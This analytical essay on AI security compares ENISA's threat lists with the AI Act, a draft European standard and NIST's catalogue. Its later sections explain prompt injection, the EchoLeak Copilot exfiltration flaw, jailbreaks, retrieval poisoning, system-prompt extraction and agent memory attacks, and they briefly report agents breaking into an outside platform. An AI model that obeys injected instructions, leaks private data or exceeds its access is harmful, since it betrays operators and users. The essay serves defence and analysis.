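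ENISA explains such drift well in its 2020 chapter on the lifecycle but doesn't name it in any row of Annex B. The row on "ML model performance degradation" attributes the problem to data governance policies, system crashes and lost connections rather than drift. The closest description is in a row filed under malicious activity, which mentions users who don't understand when a change calls for retraining. In 2021, ENISA left inaccurate models out of its list of threats. Its control on defining and monitoring indicators would catch the problem, but it is listed under poisoning, compromised components and application failure, so the bank would have to realise for itself that the control also helps with drift caused by inflation.

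## Use of the reports in EU law, standards and ENISA's later work

EU law will soon require some companies to protect their AI systems against much the same attacks as those on ENISA's lists, which are not binding. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and access to essential services. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph names several attacks on machine learning.

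The bank's fraud classifier probably isn't a high-risk system, because the act's entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection. If the bank used a similar model to decide who gets a loan, Article 15 would apply.

### The attacks named in Article 15(5)

Paragraph 5 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address the items in the first column of the table below.

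| Article 15(5) | Closest entry in ENISA's 2021 list | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (manipulating the training data) | Poisoning, including label modification | Close |
| Model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components used in training) | Poisoning | Close, but ENISA has one entry for data and models |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion (inputs designed to cause a mistake) | Evasion | Close |
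| Confidentiality attacks | Oracle; model or data disclosure | The law combines two of ENISA's threats |
| Model flaws | None | A flaw is a vulnerability, not an attack |
| Not named | Compromise of components | Partly covered by model poisoning |
| Not named | Denial of service, including sponge examples | Possibly covered by the general requirement |
| Not named | Failure or malfunction; human error | Largely covered by paragraph 4 |

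The law's single category for confidentiality attacks is easier to apply than ENISA's two. If a merchant copies the bank's model by studying its scores, nobody has to decide whether this is an oracle attack or disclosure. However, the law's wording doesn't indicate that the attacker may be a customer who only sends inputs and reads the answers.

Article 15 covers more of ENISA's list than the attacks it names. A sponge example that makes a system miss its deadline arguably alters its "performance". Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups as one way to do this. For systems that keep learning, it also requires developers to limit feedback loops, like the one in the bank's fraud model, so that biased outputs don't distort later inputs.

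Paragraph 5 may be narrower than ENISA's list of threat actors, which includes employees. The law refers to unauthorised third parties, and it isn't clear that a clerk who deliberately mislabels payments would count. A company that wants to protect its model should still consider the risk from employees.

### Did ENISA influence the wording?

The 2021 report came too late to influence the first version of Article 15. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 (Polemi and Praça, *Multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI*, 2023), eight months before ENISA published its list of attacks. The proposal already named data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws. Negotiators later added model poisoning and confidentiality attacks.

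Both additions have counterparts in the 2021 report, but that is weak evidence of influence. Researchers had by then been writing about stolen models, exposed training data and backdoors for years, and any specialist would have given a similar list of the main attacks on machine learning. Shared wording that was peculiar to ENISA would be stronger evidence, but the law doesn't use "oracle", ENISA's most distinctive term. ENISA also never groups its threats under the law's term "confidentiality attacks".

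The case that the 2020 report influenced Article 15 is slightly stronger. The Commission had suggested in its White Paper that ENISA assess the threats to AI, and ENISA published the result four months before the proposal, so the drafters may well have read it. But Article 15 doesn't mention ENISA, and its text only resembles parts of the 2020 list, whose 96 rows include earthquakes and contract disputes as well as poisoning and adversarial examples.

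ENISA has a clearer role in applying the act. *On the role of ENISA in cybersecurity for AI* (Beltrán Pardo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) points to a recital under which the Commission is to cooperate with the agency on the cybersecurity of AI systems. ENISA also belongs to the forum that advises on implementing the act.

### When Article 15 will apply

The AI Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force a week before that date, according to the law firm Cooley. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the amending law delayed most of the obligations in Chapter III of the act, which contains Article 15.

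Under the new dates reported in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the bank's hypothetical loan model, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028.

### The draft European standard

Article 15 lists which attacks to address but not how much protection is enough. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a standard to fill in the details. They sent the draft, *prEN 18282*, to their national members for comment in May 2026 and planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A draft carries no such presumption and may still change.

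The draft takes its main categories from the AI Act. Its chapter on measures has separate parts on data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, in the same order as Article 15(5), followed by a part on generative models. A company preparing for the Act will therefore sort its work by the Act's categories, and using ENISA's will be optional.

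Some of the content is still close to ENISA's. The draft's examples of confidentiality attacks are model inversion, membership inference and model extraction, the same three that ENISA lists under oracle attacks. The draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from another unfinished standard, ISO/IEC 27090, which was a draft international standard when CEN-CENELEC cited it in May. The draft gives no source for its definitions of evasion and confidentiality attacks. As with the law, the overlap could come from research that is widely read in the field.

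Several of the draft's definitions address problems with ENISA's lists. An adversarial example still has to involve a small change, but the draft defines evasion separately, as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. That definition fits the fraudster who spends €500 instead of €900. The draft also defines an attack in which malicious code runs when someone loads a model, a danger that ENISA's entry on unsafe models doesn't make clear. Data poisoning now includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while in use.

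For each type of attack, the draft has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. "Control" here means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, whereas in ENISA's reports it covers any protective measure.

If the bank discovered that false disputes had poisoned its model, most of ENISA's 13 controls against poisoning would come too late to help. The benefit of the draft's headings is that the bank would also have to consider what to do after the discovery. It might respond by going back to an older model, resolve the problem by removing the false disputes and retraining, and control future damage by capping the number of disputes that count from any one customer.

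The draft also covers two steps that ENISA left open. One chapter explains how to decide which risks are relevant and which are acceptable, and the chapter on testing includes acceptance criteria. Another section covers what testers should assume attackers know. Defensive distillation shows why this matters, since it looked strong until Carlini and Wagner attacked it with the defense in mind.

The draft, however, leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards, apart from some recommended organisational measures in an annex. ENISA's 2021 report lists ordinary measures together with those specific to machine learning, which a small company may find more convenient than combining several standards itself. The draft also allows a provider to replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure, if the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. This flexibility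 is sensible given how many defences have failed, but two companies could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

### ENISA's 2023 verdict on its own reports

Polemi and Praça wrote their framework for ENISA to give companies and authorities good practices to use until standards were ready. They correctly expected the standards to take longer than the law. The AI Act had been in force for 21 months when the draft standard for Article 15 went out for comment.

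They also wrote that ENISA's two earlier studies don't fully cover the AI lifecycle from concept to decommissioning, the associated infrastructure or the whole supply chain. These gaps are real, but the statement leaves out the duplicate rows in the 2020 list and the fact that some of the defences recommended in 2021 had already failed.

The framework, with its three layers of ordinary, AI-specific and sector-specific practices, builds on the two earlier studies and doesn't replace them.

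Polemi and Praça also surveyed national authorities about how they set and enforce security requirements for AI, and found that their readiness was low.

### AI in the annual threat landscapes

ENISA's general threat landscapes record what attackers did in a given period, organised mainly by type of attacker and by sector. The 2020 AI landscape was meant to list everything that could go wrong with one technology, so the general landscapes did not become the place to update that list.

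*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,875 incidents from July 2024 to June 2025. Its section on AI describes the technology both as a tool for attackers and as a target, but most of the examples are of attackers using AI. Criminals used language models to write phishing emails and malware, cloned voices for fraud, and set up fake websites for popular AI products to spread malware.

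In the section on AI, Boutemeur and colleagues cite a report by the security company KnowBe4, according to which more than 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent. In their summary, they apply this figure to all observed "social engineering", a broader term for manipulating people that also covers phone calls, for example. The section supports only the claim about phishing emails, and even that could include emails in which AI only corrected the grammar.

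On attacks against AI systems, Boutemeur and colleagues report that attackers used poisoned models on public platforms to distribute malicious software. They also describe a critical flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let attackers run their own code on it. Both examples fit ENISA's entries on compromised components. Their third example, the "Rules File Backdoor" attack, fits less well because it hides instructions in the configuration files that AI coding assistants read.

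Boutemeur and colleagues conclude from public evidence that misuse of AI tools is more frequent than direct attacks on AI systems. ENISA deliberately left criminals who use AI as a tool out of its 2020 list, so this finding doesn't contradict it. But the finding does mean that a company with a limited security budget shouldn't spend all of it on protecting its models. A bank's employees, for example, may be more likely to receive a convincing fake email than its classifier is to receive an adversarial example.

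ENISA (2026) published the next edition in September, without a chapter on AI. It covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, according to Pogorelec's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026). Its summary mentions that criminals, states and propagandists continued to build AI into their operations. In the accompanying press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, ENISA says it expects attackers to make more use of new AI models. Euronews carried a similar warning in November, in *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

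### The July 2026 note on frontier AI

ENISA's note on the most capable models also focuses mainly on attackers who use AI. Its central concern is that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a software flaw and the first attack on it. ENISA cites industry research showing that attackers can exploit a new flaw within 15 minutes of its disclosure.

One organisation told ENISA that it had catalogued about 80 flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. It then found about 500 a day with the newest AI tools. This single case may be extreme, but it illustrates why ENISA now considers sorting and fixing flaws a bigger problem than finding them.

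The note affects how a reader should apply the 2021 report, even though it doesn't change the list of threats. One of the 37 controls is to check software components for vulnerabilities. Suppose the bank checks its open-source library every Sunday, before it retrains the model. If flaws become public at random times during the week, the bank will check for each one three and a half days later on average. That delay may have been acceptable in 2021, but an attacker may now need only 15 minutes.

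The note briefly covers attacks against AI systems. ENISA lists model poisoning among the threats that service providers should prepare for, and warns that attackers increasingly enter organisations through the AI and software supply chain, for instance in a trusted update. ENISA calls its recommendations an initial set and plans to expand them.

### Has ENISA revised its lists?

ENISA has added to the two reports but doesn't appear to have revised either. In an undated overview of the agency's AI work, the European Commission lists the framework, case studies on medical imaging and electricity demand, an analysis of standards, and a study of research needs, but no new edition of either report.

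A June 2025 paper by Beltrán Pardo and colleagues, members of a group that advises ENISA, also suggests that the work is unfinished. The paper, which doesn't represent the agency's official position, still uses the 2020 report's division of the subject into protecting AI, defending with AI and attacking with AI. Its short list of weaknesses specific to AI includes prompt injection, which has no entry in either of ENISA's lists.

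They asked ENISA for a practical guide to securing AI systems, a simple risk worksheet for small companies, measures for assessing how secure a system is, and an open library of worked examples. The 2020 report had promised use cases. The worksheet could have helped the bank's analyst, who found that 34 of ENISA's 37 controls matched the bank's threats and had to choose among them. They also stressed the need for standard terms and taxonomies within the EU. ENISA's two lists don't provide these, because they are separate and no table matches one to the other.

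ENISA has not published a second edition of the 2021 report. A new edition could extend the catalogue and correct its errors, such as listing defensive distillation as a defence against evasion.

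## Threats from language models and agents that have no entry

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Many of the threats ENISA lists apply to language models too, since attackers can poison their training data or extract passages they have memorised. But neither of ENISA's lists has an entry for the main threats that arise because people give these models instructions in ordinary language and companies connect them to email, files and other programs.

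Suppose the bank gives its complaints staff an assistant, built on a language model, that summarises customers' emails, looks up their files and drafts replies.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The bank's developers write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "Summarise the complaint and never reveal another customer's details". When an employee asks for a summary, the program joins the system prompt, the employee's request and the customer's email into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token:

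*P*(next token | system prompt, request, email)

Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as one stream of text. The program can put tags around the email to mark it as data, but the tags are also tokens and only change how likely the model is to treat the email that way. If the email contains the sentence "Recommend a full refund", the model may treat it as part of the complaint or follow it as an instruction. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in the model's input to make the model follow it against the wishes of its operator or user.

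The fraud model doesn't have this weakness. It takes each payment as three numbers and multiplies them by three weights, and no purchase amount can make it ignore a weight.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by NIST, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. In an indirect one, the attacker is a third party who puts the text in something the model will process later, such as an email or a web page, and the user is often the victim.

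Checking the input's format doesn't help, because an email with an injected instruction is still a valid email. Restricting access to the model doesn't help against indirect injection either, because the sender never logs in to the assistant and the employee who does is authorized to use it.

Databases have long had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, but a language model has no separate channel for the email. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 8 December 2025 against equating the two attacks, because prompt injection may be worse and harder to counter. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises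 Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* adds that the problem may never go away completely, so defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact.

### Why the entry on evasion doesn't fit

ENISA defined evasion as making a slight change to an ordinary input, such as the photograph of the cat. A prompt injection doesn't have to start from an ordinary input, because the attacker can write the whole email, and the instruction in it can be long and conspicuous. Evasion also causes the model to mislabel the photograph, whereas a model that recommends the refund may have captured the meaning of the sentence correctly. Its error is acting on the sentence instead of summarising it.

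The two attacks do overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who use gradients or automated searches to find strings of text that make a model comply, much as other attackers search for adversarial examples. Several defences also come from research on evasion, including adversarial training, detectors, and a method similar to randomised smoothing that alters a prompt in several random ways and combines the answers. None of them gives full protection, and an attacker who can send hundreds of malicious emails is still likely to get at least one past a filter that stops 99% of them.

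ENISA's other entries cover parts of the problem. Its oracle attacks reveal information about a model or its training data, but the customer files that the assistant looks up are not part of either. The bank could record a leak of those files as "data disclosure", but none of the causes ENISA gives for that entry is an instruction hidden in an email, so the entry wouldn't explain how the leak happened.

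### A flaw in Microsoft's office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails, files, chats and internal documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw in Copilot that the research group Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could email malicious instructions to an employee. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it look up private data and put the data into a link to the attacker's server.

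The flaw became public on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had received the report and prepared a fix. The record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a public database of security flaws, gives the cause as "Ai command injection". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Three days after publication, the US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

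TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the flaw got around Copilot's strict permission rules. Such rules check what the employee may see, but not whether a stranger's email prompted the search.

The table below considers how ENISA's controls would have affected such an attack.

| ENISA's control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Give each role only the access it needs (least privilege) | Limits how much can leak, but doesn't prevent a leak |
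| Include the application in incident detection (logging) | Can reveal a leak and its extent afterwards |
| Carry out security checks before release | Might have found the flaw, since outside researchers did |
| Control all data the model uses | Little, because an email assistant has to process messages from strangers |
| Reduce the information the model gives | Little, because the employee is entitled to the information |
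| Follow identity and access policies | None, because the attacker never logs in |
| Use differential privacy; clean the training data | None, because the leaked documents aren't training data |

Least privilege would help most if the bank applied it to the assistant as well as to the staff. Suppose a complaints employee may open 40,000 customer files. If the assistant has the same rights, one malicious email could expose any of them. If the program lets the assistant open only the file of the customer whose complaint is on the screen, the attacker can reach only that one. ENISA's definition covers all components of the model, so a careful reader could derive this measure from it, but the definition does not address what the model itself should be allowed to do.

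ENISA asks for "appropriate logs" without specifying what to record or what to look for. A log of who signed in would show nothing unusual, so the bank would need to record which documents the assistant retrieved for each answer and which links it produced, and then look for links to unfamiliar addresses.

The most direct remedy would be an ordinary program that removes every link to an outside address before the answer appears, but it isn't among the 37 controls. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends safeguards like this, which work outside the language model and limit what the system can do. It calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools.

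Willison points out that this kind of theft requires three things in one system: private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The bank's assistant needs customer files and emails to do its job, so the ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to remove.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several models with different permissions, so the bank could also split the work between two models. The first would process the email but have no access to files. It could return only a date and one of five types of complaint, and an ordinary program would check that it had returned nothing else. The second model would look up the file without receiving the email's text. A customer could still lie about the type of complaint, but couldn't pass an instruction to the second model. However, the second model would also miss any details in the email beyond the date and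 type of complaint.

### Harmful output requested by an authorised user

Suppose the bank offers a similar assistant to its customers, and one uses it to write fraudulent emails in the bank's own style. The customer has a valid account, the assistant leaks no data, and the service keeps running. The victims are the people who receive the emails, and they may have no connection with the assistant.

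ENISA's three basic properties don't describe this well. Confidentiality and availability are intact, and integrity is compromised only if it covers what the bank wants the model to write. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add "misuse enablement" to the attacker's possible goals, alongside damage to availability, integrity and privacy. They define it as getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. People usually call a direct attack of this kind a jailbreak.

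Their category has a gap too. If the bank never restricted the writing of emails, the fraudster hasn't bypassed a restriction, so the definition doesn't apply. The definition also leaves the owner to decide which uses are harmful. That makes sense for a catalogue of techniques, because the same technique may work whether someone wants a fraudulent email or instructions for a weapon.

ENISA's decision to leave out criminals who use AI was reasonable for criminals who run their own models. It works less well for the bank, which has to prevent misuse of its own system. Some of ENISA's controls would still help, since the bank could log requests and close the accounts of customers who abuse the assistant, but neither list would lead the bank to consider this kind of misuse.

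### Fabricated output

A language model can also state falsehoods when nobody is attacking it. It produces likely continuations of a text, and a likely sentence may be false. The bank's assistant might tell a customer that she has 180 days to dispute a payment when the limit is 120. If it answers 3,000 questions a day and 1% of the answers contain such an error, it gives 30 wrong answers a day.

ENISA's 2021 list omits this problem and other kinds of inaccuracy. The 2020 list has a related row on users who don't understand a model's capabilities. But in that row the fault is the user's, and the customer here can't know that the deadline is wrong.

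Vassilev and colleagues also leave out plain inaccuracy, because their catalogue covers only attacks. That reason doesn't justify the omission from ENISA's 2020 list, which includes threats other than attacks, such as mistakes, crashes and floods.

The boundary is hard to maintain in practice. Vassilev and colleagues note that indirect injection can make a model give false summaries or hide certain sources. A customer who receives the wrong deadline can't tell whether the model invented it or an attacker planted it. The bank can find out only if it has kept a record of the model's input.

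Fabrication is also harder to monitor than errors in the fraud model. A cardholder who spots a fraudulent payment usually reports it, which gives the bank a label to compare with the model's score. Nobody labels the assistant's answers unless the bank pays someone to check a sample.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

Developers often try to reduce fabrication by giving the model relevant documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. To find them, it typically turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their subjects, then compares the lists.

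One common comparison multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the question is (0.8, 0.6), a passage on dispute deadlines at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a passage on mortgages at (0, 1) scores 0.6, so the program picks the passage on deadlines. The score depends on the passage's subject and not on whether the passage is true, so a false passage on deadlines could score just as high.

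Someone who can add documents to the store can therefore influence the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document served several different goals. The attack takes effect at the next matching question, without retraining. It is easier to undo than poisoned training, because the bank only has to find and delete the document.

ENISA's 2021 definition of poisoning is broad enough to include this attack, because it covers altering data even while a model is in use. One of ENISA's controls, to control all data the model uses, suits the problem well, but the techniques it suggests for doing so are unsuitable. RONI, for instance, works by retraining the model. The closest row in the 2020 list is about corrupted data indexes and doesn't mention false documents.

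Later catalogues classify the attack differently. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues lists it as a technique of indirect prompt injection, whereas the draft European standard for the AI Act treats tampering with retrieved data as data poisoning. Prompt injection fits a document that instructs the model to recommend a refund, but a document that only gives the wrong deadline contains no instruction, so data poisoning fits it better.

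A store can also leak documents that a user shouldn't see, because the user may be able to get their contents just by asking. The program should therefore check the user's rights to each document before it passes any of the text to the model.

### Output that other programs use

A language model's output can contain a command, unlike the fraud model's, which is just a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an employee asks how many disputes arrived last week, and the model writes a database query that a program runs automatically. If an error or an injected instruction causes the model to write a command that deletes the records instead, the program may run that too. The same danger arises when a program inserts a model's output into a web page.

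None of ENISA's 37 controls requires checking a model's output before another program acts on it, though the general advice on secure development might lead an experienced programmer to add such a check. An ordinary remedy is for the bank to give the program a database account that can read records but not change them, so that a command to delete them fails regardless of its source.

### Agents with tools, credentials and memory

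An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model outputs. If the model outputs a web search query, for example, the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The cycle continues until the task is finished.

Every result an agent reads is new text that may contain an injected instruction, so the risk grows with the number of steps. If an agent opens 20 web pages and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an injection that works, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

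The harm from a hijacked agent depends on what the agent can do. If it has credentials, such as passwords or digital keys, it can act in other systems with the rights they confer, and the attacker can use those rights without stealing the credentials. This would be elevation of privilege in the usual sense, though not in ENISA's.

An agent's memory can prolong an attack. If the bank's agent saves notes between sessions, an injected instruction may end up in them and take effect weeks after someone deletes the original email. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an injection that spreads like a computer worm by making an email assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list.

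They call security research on agents an early field and give it only two paragraphs. They recommend designing systems on the assumption that injections will succeed, which is more useful to the bank than any particular defence. The bank might let the agent prepare a refund, for instance, but require an employee to approve it on a screen the agent can't alter.

### Assets and actors to add

To cover these systems, ENISA's inventory would need at least the following assets.

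| Missing asset | Reason to protect it | Nearest entry in the 2020 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It contains the operator's rules and may be a trade secret | None |
| Context (all the text the model receives for one answer) | It mixes private data with text from strangers | Raw data |
| Outputs | Other programs and people act on them | None |
| Retrieval store | False documents lead to false answers | Data indexes |
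| Tools and connections | They determine what a hijacked agent can do | Libraries |
| The agent's credentials and permissions | They give access to other systems | Access control lists |
| The agent's memory | It can carry an instruction into later sessions | Data storage |
| Restrictions on output | Without them, anyone can misuse the model | None |
| Records of prompts and actions | Investigators need them after an incident | Monitoring tools |

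Some existing entries would need only a small extension. ENISA wrote in 2020 that access control lists should cover "people as well as 'things'", which could include an agent. But it assigned these lists only to data ingestion, whereas an agent uses its permissions after deployment. System prompts need their own entry, because attackers try to obtain them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

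The list of threat actors has a different gap, because all seven are people or organisations. If a criminal hijacks the bank's agent, "cybercriminal" still fits, and the agent is his tool. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of AI agents that had broken into an outside platform. If an agent does this without an outside attacker, ENISA's closest category is the insider, but a company can't vet or dismiss an agent as it would an employee. It has to restrict the agent's access and be able to stop every running copy.

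### How NIST made room for the new threats

NIST's 2025 edition separates predictive models, such as the fraud classifier, from generative ones. Some attacks, including data poisoning, appear in both halves, but prompt injection appears only in the generative half. In a presentation on the new edition, Vassilev listed updates on the main classes of attack against generative models, on agents and on supply chains.

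The edition also introduced an index that gives each attack an identifier. Indirect prompt injection appears three times in the index, under availability, integrity and privacy, but always with the same identifier. ENISA's 2020 list also repeats threats, but no shared identifier links the repeated rows. Banks that pooled their incident records could use NIST's identifiers to count an attack once, even if they disagreed about its main effect.

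NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) also contains an error, on the first page of its index. NIST posted a notice about it on the publication page on 3 June 2025 and may correct it in a future revision.

### Could ENISA have foreseen these threats?

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, after both reports came out. ENISA can hardly be blamed for omitting an attack that specialists had not yet named, on office assistants that few companies had. It also warned readers in 2020 that mapping the assets would take time, and in 2021 that they should keep watching for new threats. Its statement that the 2021 taxonomy isn't "complete or exhaustive" is a weaker excuse, because ENISA was describing the classification of algorithms, not the list of threats.

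Misuse and fabrication were easier to foresee. In 2020, ENISA mentioned chatbots as possible targets, named creating fake data with generative models as a malicious use of AI, and referred readers to a report on criminal uses of AI by Europol, the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the security company Trend Micro. A year later, it described GPT-3 as a model that produces "human-like text" but listed it as a classifier. ENISA's method was to ask how each asset could fail, and a program that writes text can obviously fail by writing false or harmful text. ENISA missed this partly because it had limited its scope.

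The weakness behind prompt injection was also familiar, since security specialists had dealt with SQL injection for decades, but it takes hindsight to see the connection. In 2021 people usually worried about what a language model might write. The danger of giving one access to a company's emails became pressing only when companies began to do so.

ENISA's more serious failing was that it didn't apply its five steps to office assistants once such products appeared. The survey would have shown that strangers' emails and private files enter the model together, and the search for failures would have led ENISA to ask what happens if the model follows an instruction in an email. ENISA has since published broader guidance that mentions newer threats, but it hasn't repeated this exercise for its two lists. A company that relies on those lists today could secure its fraud model reasonably well and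 still connect an assistant to its customer files without considering prompt injection.
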